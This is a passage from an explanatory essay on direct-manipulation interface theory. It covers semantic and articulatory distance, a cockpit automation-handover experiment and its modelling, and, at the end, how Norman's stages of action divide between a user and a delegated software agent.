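| Low-level world | Model world | Long | Turn a picture of the valve, watch a picture of the water and work out the rate |
| Direct manipulation | Model world | Short | Drag a rate marker beside the picture of the tank to 2 |

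The low-level world explains why direct manipulation systems can be so tedious. "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" puts some then-recent systems in this corner. These feel engaging at once, but experienced users find them clumsy because they demand too many actions and decisions at the wrong level. The paper puts most of the integrated programming environments of the day in the high-level language corner, and suggests that these might be better than direct manipulation for some kinds of task.

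An interface's distance depends on the task, so its place in the diagram can change. The rate marker is direct for someone who wants a certain rate, but it belongs nearer to the low-level world for someone who wants to stop at 150 centimetres.

The distance axis also combines semantic and articulatory distance, which can differ. The command FILL AT 2 CM PER MINUTE has a short semantic distance because it expresses the operator's intention exactly, but a long articulatory distance because the typed words look nothing like rising water. High-level languages are still placed at the short end of the axis, so in practice it seems to represent mainly semantic distance.

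### Definitions, claims and measurements

Much of this theory consists of definitions, which experiments can't disprove. Semantic distance, for example, is defined as the gap between intentions and meanings. Definitions can only be judged by how useful they are, and these are useful enough to distinguish the problem with one kind of tap from the problem with another.

The theory also makes claims that could turn out to be false. Greater distance should take more mental effort, and more effort should make an interface feel less direct. Inter-referential input and output should be "crucial" to the illusion of handling real objects, and an interface with short distances should take less time to learn. The 1985 article offers no experiments to support any of this and argues from examples. (Other researchers later tried to vary distance and engagement separately.)

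To test the claim about effort, a researcher would need to measure distance without relying on effort. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the difficulty that distance is supposed to explain is also the evidence for the distance. The researcher could start with Hollan and colleagues' standard of circumlocution and count the extra steps a user has to take. In the tank example, a user with the level gauge has to do a subtraction and a division for each new reading, while a user with the rate display doesn't have to do either.

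Counting works less well when interfaces demand different kinds of effort, because nobody knows how many subtractions are as hard as remembering one arbitrary code. Hutchins and colleagues offered no common measure of effort. Nielsen thought their analysis was a major step forward, but he accepts that nobody can measure exactly how direct a mapping is.

His example of an early desktop publishing program shows why adding up the parts wouldn't work either. To set a tab, the user opened a dialog box, dragged it next to the text, dragged the tab marker and clicked OK. The text moved only after that click, and if it was in the wrong place, the user had to start again. Dragging the box and dragging the marker were both direct actions, but the operation as a whole felt very indirect.

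"Direct Manipulation Interfaces" gives a weaker account of engagement than of distance. It admits that "we know little about the actual requirements" for producing the feeling of engagement, then lists four. Two years later, Hutchins conceded that he and his coauthors had "also resorted to a checklist" on this point, which they had criticized Shneiderman for doing.

The checklist's first requirement is that distances be short, which makes engagement depend on distance, although the diagram treats the two as separate dimensions. Taken strictly, this requirement would leave the diagram's low-level world empty, because that category is for interfaces that are engaging despite long distances. "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" partly acknowledges the problem when it says that such systems give an immediate sense of engagement but not the "proper" feelings of engagement with the task. The fourth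 requirement, that users not notice the interface, comes close to restating the feeling it is supposed to explain.

Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay (2024) point out in *Instrumental Interaction* that neither Shneiderman nor Hutchins and colleagues defined the term "object of interest". They propose defining it as the conceptual object a person manipulates to achieve a goal, such as the document when someone is writing a report. By that definition, they argue, very few supposedly direct interfaces let people act on the object of interest. To resize text, a person typically selects it, finds a menu command, types a number in a dialog box and clicks OK, and only the first of these steps acts on the text itself. Even when a person enlarges text by dragging its corner, they are strictly speaking dragging a handle and not the text.

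This objection is strong against the dialog box but weaker against the handle. Hutchins and colleagues were explaining the feeling of directness, which they openly called an illusion. If people who drag the handle feel that they are stretching the text, the handle fits their theory.

Researchers can get some evidence of how direct an interface feels by listening to people work. Nielsen reports a 1989 study by Haas, who asked people to think aloud while they revised a text. The share of their remarks that were about the medium and not the writing was 3 per cent with pen and paper and 14 per cent with a computer. This is a reasonable way to measure how often people notice an interface, but the writers had probably used pens for far longer than computers, so some of the difference may come from practice.

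## When is directness the wrong goal?

Practice can make almost any interface feel direct. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert in vi, a text editor without menus or icons, who deletes a word by typing "dw". The expert reported thinking only "delete that word" before the fingers typed the letters and the word disappeared, and asked how anything could be more direct.

They reply that the gulf is still there and the expert has stopped noticing it. A beginner has to work out what to type, while the expert remembers it. The expert also leaves out some steps when describing the command. The command deletes from the cursor onwards, so the cursor must already be at the start of the word. The editor must also be in command mode, because in insert mode the same two keys add a d and a w to the text.

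The vi example isn't ideal for showing that practice doesn't reduce semantic distance. Since vi has an expression that means "delete a word", the semantic distance was already short, and the expert had mostly overcome the form of the command. The letter-writer with the formatting codes is a better example. With enough practice, that writer could change the codes and reformat the file without pausing, but would still have to do both.

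An interface can feel direct because the distance between it and the user's goals is short, or because the user has practiced. Designers need to distinguish the two, since directness that comes from practice is the result of one user's effort and not of the design. A designer who listens only to satisfied experts may decide that nothing needs fixing, while every new user still faces the whole gulf.

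According to Hutchins and colleagues, learning to think in the system's terms shortens the distance, but it may also keep some intentions from ever occurring to the user. A writer who has come to see layout as a choice between .pp and .sp may not think of wanting anything else.

### The price of a closer fit

When the designer moves the system towards the user instead, the system usually becomes less general. The command FILL AT 2 CM PER MINUTE suits an operator who wants exactly that, but it can't be used to empty the tank. At the extreme, which is the opposite of the Turing tar-pit, the tasks the designer foresaw are easy and all others are impossible.

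The programming language Lisp and the operating system UNIX tried to be both general and suited to particular tasks. Each began with a small set of simple operations and let users build specialised ones on top. Every addition brought the system closer to somebody's task. But the manuals became enormous, and according to Hutchins and colleagues, not even the experts knew everything the systems contained. Users could express what they wanted with less effort, but they had to work harder to find out whether a command for it existed.

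Norman included UNIX in a short list of systems that had influenced him, because its small operations can be combined. This keeps the vocabulary small. With ten actions and ten kinds of object, a designer who provides a separate command for every pair needs 100 commands, while one who lets users combine them needs only 20 words. But users then have to do the combining, which brings back a little of the tar-pit's difficulty. Norman argued that people need high-level tools crafted for the task, and low-level tools for making and modifying them. He admitted that choosing the right level was "easier to say than to do".

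### Pointing and describing

Hutchins and colleagues ended their 1985 article with a frank account of what direct manipulation does badly:

- Repetition: doing the same thing many times is "probably best done via a script", meaning a written description of the steps that the computer then carries out.
- Variables: a user can point at a particular date on the screen, but not at "whatever today's date happens to be".
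- Sets: a picture of one file looks the same whether it stands for that file or for all files of its kind.
- Precision: the result is only as accurate as the user's hand, although the computer could often do better.
- Abstraction: some ideas are easy to put into words and hard to build into a concrete model of the task.

Several of these cases depend on the difference between pointing at something and describing it. Buxton (1993), in *HCI and the Inadequacies of Direct Manipulation Systems*, gives an example from circuit design. An AND gate followed by an inverter does the same job as a single NAND gate. To replace one such pair, an engineer can select it with the mouse and issue a command. To replace every such pair in a large circuit, the engineer needs to specify "all AND gates followed by an inverter", which can't be done by pointing with a mouse. Command languages were fairly good for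 describing things but poor for pointing at them. Buxton thought most applications need both.

He also complained that researchers had not treated this as a significant issue. Hutchins and colleagues had raised it eight years earlier, though only in a few paragraphs at the end of their paper.

Gentner and Nielsen (1996), who were fans of the Macintosh, took the criticism further by violating each of Apple's published design principles to see what kind of interface would result. They observed that pointing works only for things that are on the screen. A user can describe all the files more than a week old, or the next message from the boss, but can't point at them if the files are scattered out of sight and the message doesn't exist yet. *The Anti-Mac*, their abstract for a conference debate the year before (Gentner and Nielsen, 1995), adds that language lets people give a complicated group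 of objects or actions a single name and use that name from then on.

### Renaming 500 files

Describing a change can be faster than making it by hand. Suppose someone has 500 photographs from Lisbon named IMG_0001, IMG_0002 and so on, and wants each name to begin with "Lisbon" instead of "IMG". Renaming them by hand, at about 6 seconds each, would take about 50 minutes. Writing the rule "replace IMG with Lisbon at the start of every name" would take a minute.

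The names also need checking. Norman suggests a rough model for this sort of estimate, in which the eye examines one object at a time and moves about five times a second. At that rate, looking at 500 names takes 100 seconds. (This is optimistic, because it allows only one glance per name.)

| | By hand | By rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 3,000 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Checking | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
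| Checking as a share of the total | 3 per cent | 63 per cent |

The rule cuts the time spent renaming by 49 minutes. Checking takes as long as before, so it is now most of the job. It also feels different, because a person renaming by hand checks each name while typing it, with the old name still in mind, whereas a person using the rule gets 500 finished names at once.

Someone working by hand will mistype a name here and there, but a rule makes the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur. Suppose that five of the photographs came from another camera and have names beginning with a lowercase "img", and that the rule is case-sensitive. It will miss all five. A user who checks 20 of the 500 names at random has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the five.

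A second description, "show every file whose name does not begin with Lisbon", would find them immediately. But it would not reveal a file the rule should have left alone, such as a scanned hotel bill called IMG_bill. To catch that one, the user has to know what was in the folder.

In *First Steps in Programming*, Blackwell treats the choice between working by hand and writing a rule as an investment of attention. Working by hand takes a moderate amount of attention and carries little risk, because the user sees each result as it happens. Writing a rule takes more attention at the start and may save a great deal later, but it may also go wrong, partly because a rule can affect things the user isn't looking at, including things that don't exist yet.

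With the numbers above, the rule pays off once the files number more than 10, since ten files at 6 seconds each take a minute by hand. Now suppose the user thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the rule will make a mess that takes ten minutes to repair. That adds an expected cost of two minutes, and the break-even point rises to 30 files:

files needed = (60 + 0.2 × 600) / 6 = 30

So a person who renames 20 files by hand may be making a sensible choice, even if a programmer would find it silly. Blackwell makes the same point about people who stay up late to press "record" because they don't trust themselves to program the video recorder. He simulated this kind of decision for one small task, correcting a repeated spelling mistake either one by one or with search-and-replace. The paper doesn't report measurements from real users, so the model is better for explaining why people hesitate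 than for predicting when they will.

### Too little intelligence, or too much

Renaming photographs is tedious but not difficult. Other tasks are difficult in themselves, and they stay difficult even if the interface becomes invisible. A direct interface can then expose the user's lack of skill, which is why Hutchins and colleagues warned against equating directness with ease of use.

Norman admired Bill Budge's Pinball Construction Set, a 1983 program for building electronic pinball games by moving the parts around on the screen. It had no illegal operations and no error messages, and his four-year-old son learned to use it with almost no training. But neither of them could make a good pinball game. Balls got stuck in odd corners, or the action was too fast or too slow. Each problem was easy to fix, but there was always another. Norman wished that the tools would "do as I am intending,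 not as I am doing".

He wanted intelligent tools but saw a danger in them. An intelligent tool that gives no sign of how it works or what it is doing can leave the user feeling like a bystander while unexplained things happen. People may lose control of both what the system does and how it does it, which he called overautomation. A tool with too little intelligence also leaves people feeling out of control, because they have too much to work out. He thought the same tension existed in factories, offices and cockpits, where people want machines to make up for their inadequacies but also want to feel in charge of the outcome.

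Norman's remedy was to build tools that "make visible their operations and assumptions". In the pinball program, for example, a tool might move a bumper to stop balls getting stuck. It could show which bumper it had moved, and that it had assumed the player wanted every ball to come back into play. A player who had meant to build a trap could then put the bumper back. For the photographs, a tool could likewise list the old and new names before changing anything, and note that it treats capital and lowercase letters as different.

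### Feedback in the cockpit

Three years later, in *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) applied the argument to aircraft, blaming accidents on missing feedback rather than on automation itself. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

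Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying would still have been automated. But the first officer, unlike the autopilot, would probably have mentioned having to correct the plane more and more, and somebody would have looked for the reason.

That is plausible, but it's a thought experiment, and one of Norman's cases shows that colleagues don't always talk. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, which didn't seem alarming because this captain hardly ever answered. The case supports Norman's claim that a lack of feedback can be deadly even without automation, but it doesn't show that better feedback would be enough to make automation safe.

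Making something visible isn't enough either. On another flight, an autopilot masked a fuel leak by turning the control wheel to keep the plane level. The wheel was in front of the pilots the whole time, but they noticed its position only after the second officer pointed out an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the accident report. Norman wanted continual feedback like the kind crew members give one another in conversation, without too many alarms. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

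Norman thought that the automated equipment of the day was powerful enough to take over from people but not powerful enough to handle every abnormality or to explain itself. Removing some of the automation could help, but he thought the underlying problem was too little capability. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) makes the same argument about cars. He welcomes full automation but fears the stage before it, when drivers stop paying attention because the car nearly always works without them. He therefore wants drivers not only to receive feedback but also to keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car steers and brakes. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that designers can aim for high levels of both human control and automation.

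Gentner and Nielsen disagreed about feedback with Norman, who was on the opposing side in the 1995 debate as a defender of the Macintosh principles. They compared a computer to a new employee. A supervisor wants detailed reports at first, but as confidence grows, "no news is good news", and the employee need only report problems they can't handle. This rule would have worked badly on the 747, because the autopilot could handle the failing engine for a while and would have had nothing to report until it was nearly too late. The rule is reasonable for the photographs, as long as the user keeps a copy of the old names.

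## Has the theory been tested?

Norman based his argument about cockpits on accident reports and a thought experiment. The case for direct manipulation in offices also began with examples, but by the mid-1980s researchers were measuring people at work. Most of them compared whole styles of interface, such as icons and typed commands. A test of the theory needs to vary distance and engagement separately, and very few of them did this.

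### Icons against commands

Whiteside, Jones and colleagues (1985), in *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces*, measured the performance and preferences of 76 people with varying computer experience on seven interfaces that used typed commands, menus or icons. The interfaces differed greatly in usability, but style didn't account for the differences: "interface style is not related to performance or preference (but careful design is)". People had trouble with feedback, help and finding their way around in all three styles. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, report that new users in the study did worse with icons than with menus or commands, although Shneiderman had expected new users to learn iconic systems quickly.

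In *Evaluating User Interface Complexity*, Karat (1987) found large differences in favour of direct manipulation. According to Ballas and colleagues' summary, pointing at pictures of files and dragging them was consistently faster than using commands for several filing tasks, though commands were faster for one type of task.

Karat also built formal models of what a person has to know to use each system. The models failed to predict the advantage accurately, which he attributed to the fact that they did not account for errors. This is a problem for measuring distance by counting what a user must know or do, because two systems can take the same number of steps when all goes well and still differ greatly when the user makes a mistake.

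Comparisons like these can't isolate distance or engagement because the systems differ in too many ways. Suppose one person deletes a file by dragging its icon to a wastebasket, another types a command, and the first is quicker. The first person didn't have to recall a command or spell a file name, could see the file, and saw it disappear. The difference in their times combines the effects of all these things with the quality of each system's design, which may be why a good command language can beat a poor set of icons.

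Research on cockpits also gave mixed results. Ballas and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which pilots did better with a moving map drawn roughly from their viewpoint through the window. In a 1989 study of warning displays, however, a written checklist helped, but a picture of the cockpit showing which controls to use in an emergency did not.

### A cockpit with four interfaces

Ballas and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory studied systems in which a computer takes over one of a pilot's tasks when another becomes too demanding, then returns it when the workload falls. The risk is an automation deficit, a drop in performance just after a person resumes a task that the computer has been doing. The pilot may respond more slowly or less accurately, or may feel out of control.

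They predicted that direct manipulation would reduce this deficit, because a short distance and a sense of engagement should make it easier to follow the task while the computer does it, and so easier to resume it. This was a good test because the prediction concerned one particular moment in a complicated job, and they built the interfaces specially for the test.

Twenty members of the laboratory's staff took part, two of them licensed pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft, which sometimes moved faster and became harder to follow. They also used a second window alongside to assess other targets: fighters, other aeroplanes and missile sites on the ground. Whenever the gunsight task became hard, the computer took over the assessments.

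A target in the second window was black at first and changed colour as it came closer. Red meant the simulated sensors had classified it as hostile, and blue meant neutral. In both cases, the person only had to confirm the classification. Amber meant the sensors couldn't classify the target, so the person had to do so from its behaviour. A fighter was hostile if its bearing stayed constant and neutral if it was bearing away. An aeroplane was hostile at a speed of 800 and neutral at 300. A missile site was hostile if the person's own plane would pass within its range.

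The researchers built four interfaces for these assessments by combining two displays with two ways of responding.

| | Touchscreen | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Moving picture, like a radar screen | Touch the target's symbol, then a strip marked HOSTILE or NEUTRAL | Find the target in the picture, then press a key for hostile or neutral and a key for its number |
| Table of targets, updated continuously | Touch the target's row, then one of the same strips | Find the target in the table, then press the same two keys |

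The picture was meant to have a short semantic distance and the table a long one. The touchscreen was meant to provide engagement because people acted on the symbols or rows that the computer displayed, whereas with the keypad they read in one place and entered their answer in another. The picture with the touchscreen was direct manipulation, the table with the keypad stood in for a command language, and the other two combinations were hybrids.

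Five people were randomly assigned to each interface. They trained on each task alone and then on both together before the computer began taking over. Twelve of the participants returned four months later and repeated the experiment after three minutes of retraining.

### What happened at the handover

Ballas and colleagues measured the deficit by comparing how quickly people made their first decision after a handover with how quickly they made their seventh, about a minute later.

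| Interface | First decision | Seventh decision | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and touchscreen | Fast | Fast | Almost none |
| Picture and keypad | Slow | Faster | Clear |
| Table and touchscreen | Slow | Faster | Clear |
| Table and keypad | Slow | Slow | Smaller than in the hybrids |

The last row shows that the deficit can be misleading. The deficit is the difference between two response times, so it is small when someone is slow both times. People with the table and keypad had a smaller deficit than people with either hybrid only because they were still slow a minute later. The columns for the two decisions are more informative, and show that people needed both the picture and the touchscreen to respond quickly straight away, but a minute later either one was enough.

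Among the people who came back, the deficit differed between interfaces, with F(3,8) = 11.9 and p < .002. F compares the variation between interfaces with the variation among people using the same interface. If the interfaces made no difference, fewer than two in a thousand such experiments would produce an F this large. The numbers in brackets reflect a small test, with 12 people across four interfaces, or an average of three per interface. The first round, with all 20 people, gave similar results.

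Over the whole session, the four groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. The slower groups caught up in quiet periods, when targets changed colour less often. So the experiment shows an advantage for direct manipulation only in the first seconds after a handover, though those seconds may matter most in a combat aircraft.

Even there, the picture wasn't always the better display. The deficit was larger with the table when people had to classify an amber target, but larger with the picture when they only had to confirm a red or blue one. This interaction was also statistically significant. Ballas and colleagues suggest that confirming a target requires only its colour, which is easy to find in a column, and that the rest of the picture gets in the way. They concede that the theory gave them no prediction about simple decisions, and that it assumes a single representation for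 a whole application when different decisions may need different ones.

People were also more accurate on simple decisions than on complex ones, getting 95 per cent of confirmations right but only 78 per cent of classifications. They did worst when they had to watch whether a number, such as a fighter's bearing, was changing. The operator with the water tank had a similar problem, wanting to know a rate but having a gauge that showed only levels.

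The touchscreen made one task more direct, but it also made the other task harder. Just after a handover, people who used it were worse at keeping the gunsight on the enemy aircraft than people who used the keypad. They had been tracking that aircraft all along, so the difficulty didn't come from resuming a task. Ballas and colleagues think that reaching for a spot on the screen, which is itself a kind of aiming, interfered with aiming the joystick.

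In a questionnaire, people with the picture said they were more aware of the tactical situation when automation ended and better able to anticipate the change. Many had noticed that activity picked up just before they got the task back. People with the table hadn't, although both displays showed the same targets at the same moments. These answers came from 24 rating scales, five of which showed significant differences. At the usual threshold, about one of the 24 would show a difference by chance, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be a fluke.

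### What did they vary?

With only five people per interface, a single quick person can noticeably shift a group's average, and it matters which groups the two pilots were in. The retest suggests that the effect lasts, but it used some of the same people with the same interfaces, so it can't rule out that one group had better operators.

A harder problem, which more volunteers wouldn't solve, is that the experiment probably varied both semantic and articulatory distance, in proportions nobody can state. Ballas and colleagues say that they varied semantic distance by comparing a picture with a table. But Hutchins and colleagues had used almost the same comparison, a moving graph and a table of numbers, to illustrate articulatory distance, the gap between a display's form and its meaning. The picture did also show each target's position, which the table lacked and which someone trying to stay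 aware of the whole situation would want to know. For deciding whether an aeroplane was hostile, though, both displays had the answer and differed mainly in form.

The touchscreen is also hard to classify. It let people act on what they saw, which is the inter-referential input that engagement is supposed to depend on. But it also replaced two keypresses with two reaches and removed the need to match a target to its number, so a faster response could come from engagement or from having less to look up.

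Ballas and colleagues acknowledged that distance and engagement were hard to define in practice, and that they could not say how much of either their interfaces had. Any interface that lets people do the job bridges the gulfs somehow, and even the table with the keypad must have had a fairly short distance, because the researchers had worked hard to make it suit the task. They left out the targets' coordinates, showed only the attribute that mattered for each type of target, and arranged the columns so that the eye could move across them efficiently.

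They also suspected that the two factors were not independent. If they were, an interface that lacked both should have combined the deficits of the two hybrids, and it didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people with the table and keypad were slow at the seventh decision too, so their deficit was bound to be small. The theory itself gives a better reason for the suspicion. It makes short distances a requirement for engagement, so strictly speaking nobody could build all four combinations of the two factors.

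Loose vocabulary also made the theory harder to test. Flach (1988) noted in *Direct Manipulation, Direct Engagement, and Direct Perception* that researchers used the word "direct" "quite liberally". They applied it to Shneiderman's way of controlling a computer, to the feeling of engagement described by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, and to the psychologist James Gibson's account of perception.

Ballas and colleagues also complained that the theory was little use for the details of design. Whether the two windows were side by side or one above the other affected how easily people could use a different hand for each task. The researchers couldn't use the ideas of distance and engagement to decide between the two arrangements, so they chose by trial and error.

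### A simulated pilot

One way to avoid relying on these definitions is to ask what the eyes and hands were doing. David Kieras and David Meyer at the University of Michigan had a computer program that could address this, EPIC (Executive Process-Interactive Control), which simulates a person doing a task. The researcher writes the person's know-how as if–then rules, connects the program to a simulated display, and sees what it does and how long it takes.

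EPIC's rules run in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Any number of rules can run at once, so the limits come from its simulated body. The eye can look at only one place at a time. In *An Overview of the EPIC Architecture for Cognition and Performance*, Kieras and Meyer (1995) give it sharp vision within one degree of that point, cruder vision within ten degrees and very little beyond. Both hands share one channel. To press a button with the right index finger, the program takes 50 milliseconds to select the hand, 50 to select the finger, 50 to start the movement and 10 to make it, for a total of 160.

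*Predicting Human Performance in Dual-Task Tracking and Decision Making with Computational Models* (Kieras and Meyer, June 1995) describes a preliminary model of one of the four cockpit interfaces, the picture with the keypad. To explain the automation deficit, Kieras and Meyer assume that people ignore the assessments while the computer is making them, since otherwise there would be little point in having the computer do it. When the task comes back, several targets are usually waiting and the person doesn't know which changed colour first, so the simulated person picks one at random. This explanation does not mention distance or engagement.

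Suppose three targets are waiting and each takes one second to deal with. In the right order, the target that changed first is dealt with immediately. In random order, it is equally likely to come first, second or third, so it waits an average of one second:

average wait = (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 second

Order alone doesn't minimize the average reaction time here, although Kieras and Meyer say that working in order does. The target that changed last now waits one second instead of two, but the average over all three stays the same. The average rises when the simulated person wastes a look on a target that is still black, or on one that has turned white because the computer has already dealt with it, and has to choose again.

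On two of the original scenarios, the model produced a deficit of about 500 milliseconds, compared with about 800 for real people using this interface across all the scenarios. That is encouraging for a first attempt, but Kieras and Meyer call the model preliminary and did not yet claim a close fit. The model also used a simple strategy in which the person stops tracking until the assessments are done. In their earlier model of an easier experiment, a similar strategy greatly overestimated the tracking errors. That model fit well only when the simulated eye glanced at the signal and went straight back to the tracking task.

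This explanation doesn't easily account for the touchscreen results in the cockpit study. People with the touchscreen saw the same picture and had the same reason to ignore it during automation, so they should also have lost track of which target changed first, but they had almost no deficit. Either something about touching the targets helped, or the five people in that group were unusually good at finding the right one. The questionnaire answers fit the model only partly. People could describe roughly what had happened during automation, such as how many targets there were, but not the details, so they had paid some attention, but perhaps not enough to remember the order.

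Kieras, Meyer and Ballas (2001), in *Towards demystification of direct manipulation*, later argued that so many psychological mechanisms interact in direct manipulation that intuition is a poor guide to how well an interface will perform. That fits the cockpit, where the touchscreen helped with one task and hindered the other. Their subtitle describes a model that "charts the gulf of execution", so they still used the concept of the gulfs.

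The older concepts are still useful alongside the preliminary model. One remedy suggested for the model's display is to blink the target that changed first, so that the person can find it at a glance. The person wants to know which target is next, but the display has no way of showing it, which in the older vocabulary is a semantic distance in the gulf of evaluation. Someone using the theory could have found the omission without a simulation, but couldn't have estimated the half-second delay it would cause.

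### The price of a glance

One supposed advantage of direct manipulation is that it keeps information on the screen, so people don't have to remember it. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) tested whether people will look at the screen when looking takes slightly more effort than remembering.

Seventy-two undergraduates programmed a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. For each show, a separate window gave the start time, end time, day and channel. Students repeated each show until they had programmed it correctly twice in a row. The task itself didn't require any memorising, because students could look up each detail at any point, enter it and forget it.

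The three groups of 24 students had different access to the answers. The first group could always see them. For the second, a grey box covered each answer until a student moved the mouse to it and clicked. The third group also had grey boxes, but had to learn the answers and pass a test on them before each attempt. Gray and Fu used earlier models of eye movements, mouse movements and memory to estimate how long each option would take.

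| Group | Looking up an answer | Remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers visible | 500 ms | 500–1,000 ms |
| Answers covered | 1,000–1,500 ms | 500–1,000 ms |
| Answers memorised | 1,000–1,500 ms | 100–300 ms |

If people take whichever route is quicker, the group with covered answers should often rely on a weak memory and make the most mistakes, and the group that had memorised the answers should make the fewest. The averages came out in that order. Students who had memorised the answers needed significantly fewer attempts than either of the other groups, but the difference between covered and visible answers was not significant.

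The mistakes were easy to avoid. Gray and Fu estimated that checking all four covered answers at the end of an attempt would have taken four to six seconds, and checking four visible ones about two. A mistake meant at least one more attempt at the whole show. Yet on their successful attempts, students with covered answers opened an average of only 1.31 boxes. They usually opened a box just before they needed the answer, and hardly ever while entering a setting or immediately afterwards to check it.

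Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of another eight students to find out what people did when the answers were visible. These students looked at the answers about 4.3 times as often as the other group had clicked on them. But they, too, seldom looked immediately after entering a setting, doing so on average about once every two attempts. Gray and Fu think the students trusted either their memory or the feeling of knowing that comes from looking at a value one has just set.

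The comparison between clicks and glances is rough because it combines two experiments, one with eight people, and because people are more likely to glance at an answer by accident than to click a box by accident. The third group's success was also partly due to the study time before each attempt, which Gray and Fu left out of their calculations. It is more telling that students made avoidable mistakes even with the right answers in plain view.

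Semantic and articulatory distance can't explain the difference a grey box makes. Covered and visible answers consist of the same words in the same places, so they have the same meaning and form, but covered answers take more effort to perceive. Hutchins and colleagues assigned no distance to perception or to physical execution, which is where the touchscreen interfered with the joystick. A designer could shorten all four distances and still lose the benefit by putting the answer one click away.

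Gray and Fu took their time estimates from models of other tasks, made without reference to how the students performed, so using them to explain the students' behaviour isn't circular. Distance has never had such an independent estimate. Gray and Fu do assume that a millisecond of remembering counts the same as a millisecond of looking, which the experiments support only indirectly. The method also works best for small, routine actions. A researcher can estimate roughly how long it takes to click a grey box and read a channel number, but has no comparable figure for deciding whether a letter looks better in block paragraphs.

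## What must a user still do after handing a task to an agent?

In the cockpit experiment, the computer took over one of a person's tasks for a while and then gave it back. An agent normally keeps the task and gives back a result. Suppose someone needs a hotel for a conference in Vienna. The traveller can book a room on a website, or tell an agent, "Book me a hotel near the conference." In terms of Norman's seven stages, the work divides like this:

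| Stage | User acts | Agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The traveller wants to attend the conference rested and on time | The traveller still has this goal |
| Intention | The traveller decides on a quiet room within walking distance | The traveller asks for a hotel nearby, and the agent fills in the rest |
| Action specification | The traveller works out which site to use and which filters to set | The agent does this |
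| Execution | The traveller types, clicks and pays | The agent does this, perhaps after the traveller approves the payment |
| Perception | The traveller sees the booking page | The agent reads the page, and the traveller reads the agent's report |
| Interpretation | The traveller realises that the rate is non-refundable | The agent interprets the page, and the traveller interprets the report |
| Evaluation | The traveller decides whether the room will do | The agent compares the room with the request, and the traveller compares it with the goal |

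The agent takes over only two stages almost completely, action specification and execution. It shares the forming of an intention with the user, and both of them go through the last three stages, perception, interpretation and evaluation. To book a trip, the agent has to read each page, work out what it means and decide whether it is any closer to a booking. It may do this dozens of times before the traveller looks at anything.

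The two evaluations can differ. If a traveller asks for a hotel near the conference, the agent can book a room 200 metres away, directly above a nightclub, and correctly conclude that it did what the traveller asked, even though the traveller won't sleep because of the noise.

### Agents that help with one stage

Researchers applied Norman's stages to agents long before agents could book hotels. Lewis (1998), in *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, started from a version of the model that Norman published in 1984. He found that a wide variety of research on agents amounted to automating one of its stages of action or evaluation. At the time, the word "agent" covered software that anticipated a user's commands as well as software that acted by itself. For the traveller, a program that suggested the next search filter would help with action specification, and one that submitted the form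 would help with execution.

Lewis expected progress to come from combining methods and working on several stages at once. Current agents do this, since the same system reads the page, chooses a step and takes it. This makes them much more useful, but the user may no longer see information that would reveal a problem. A traveller who accepts a suggested filter still sees the resulting list of hotels and may notice the nightclub on the map, while one who delegates the whole booking may never see the list.

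How much of a stage to hand over is a separate choice. In course slides on interaction design, Mutlu describes systems that give people a moment to notice and reject an action. He contrasts them with Gmail's spam filter, which moves messages by itself and then shows how many are in the spam folder. An agent could hold a room for ten minutes while the traveller looks at it, or book it and send the receipt.

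Either way, the traveller takes on work that booking the room personally would not involve. Steven Lewis and Milewski (1997), in *Delegating to software agents*, count monitoring and evaluating the agent's performance as part of delegation. The textbook chapter *Automation* adds that users need to know how to delegate a task and how to intervene.

### Norman's conditions

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997, first published in Communications of the ACM in July 1994), Norman expected the main difficulties with agents to be social rather than technical. He thought people would accept agents only if they felt in control of them. For this they would need a suitable conceptual model and assurance that they could find out what an agent had done for them, that private matters would stay private, that the agent would ask before doing anything expensive or unwanted, and that they could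 trace its actions and undo any they objected to. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

The essay never mentions the two gulfs, but users can clearly evaluate an agent's work more easily if they can find out and trace what it has done. When an agent asks permission, the user does part of the evaluation before it acts. This matters most when the action can't be undone, as with booking a non-refundable room, because a record of the booking won't get the money back.

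Like Gentner and Nielsen, Norman expected people to want fewer reports as they came to trust an agent. But he thought they would always want to be able to get a complete report, just as many people like to review their bank records even though they rarely find errors.

He was more pessimistic about instructing agents. An agent might learn by watching people, or people might demonstrate a task for it to copy or use a simple programming language, but none of these methods satisfied him. Making bookings and payments depends on events the agent doesn't control, and professional programmers already knew how hard such tasks were to program. The traveller could demonstrate one booking, for example, without showing what to do when the hotel is full.

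Users can now give such instructions in plain language. The traveller doesn't have to plan for the hotel being full, because the agent can look for another one. It is still unclear how much of the gulf of execution this removes.

### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) say in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, narrow the gulf of execution by removing the need to specify and execute actions, "leaving only intention to the user". But they add that interface research had mostly taken intention for granted. Designers ask whether people can find the Bold button, but rarely why they want bold text.

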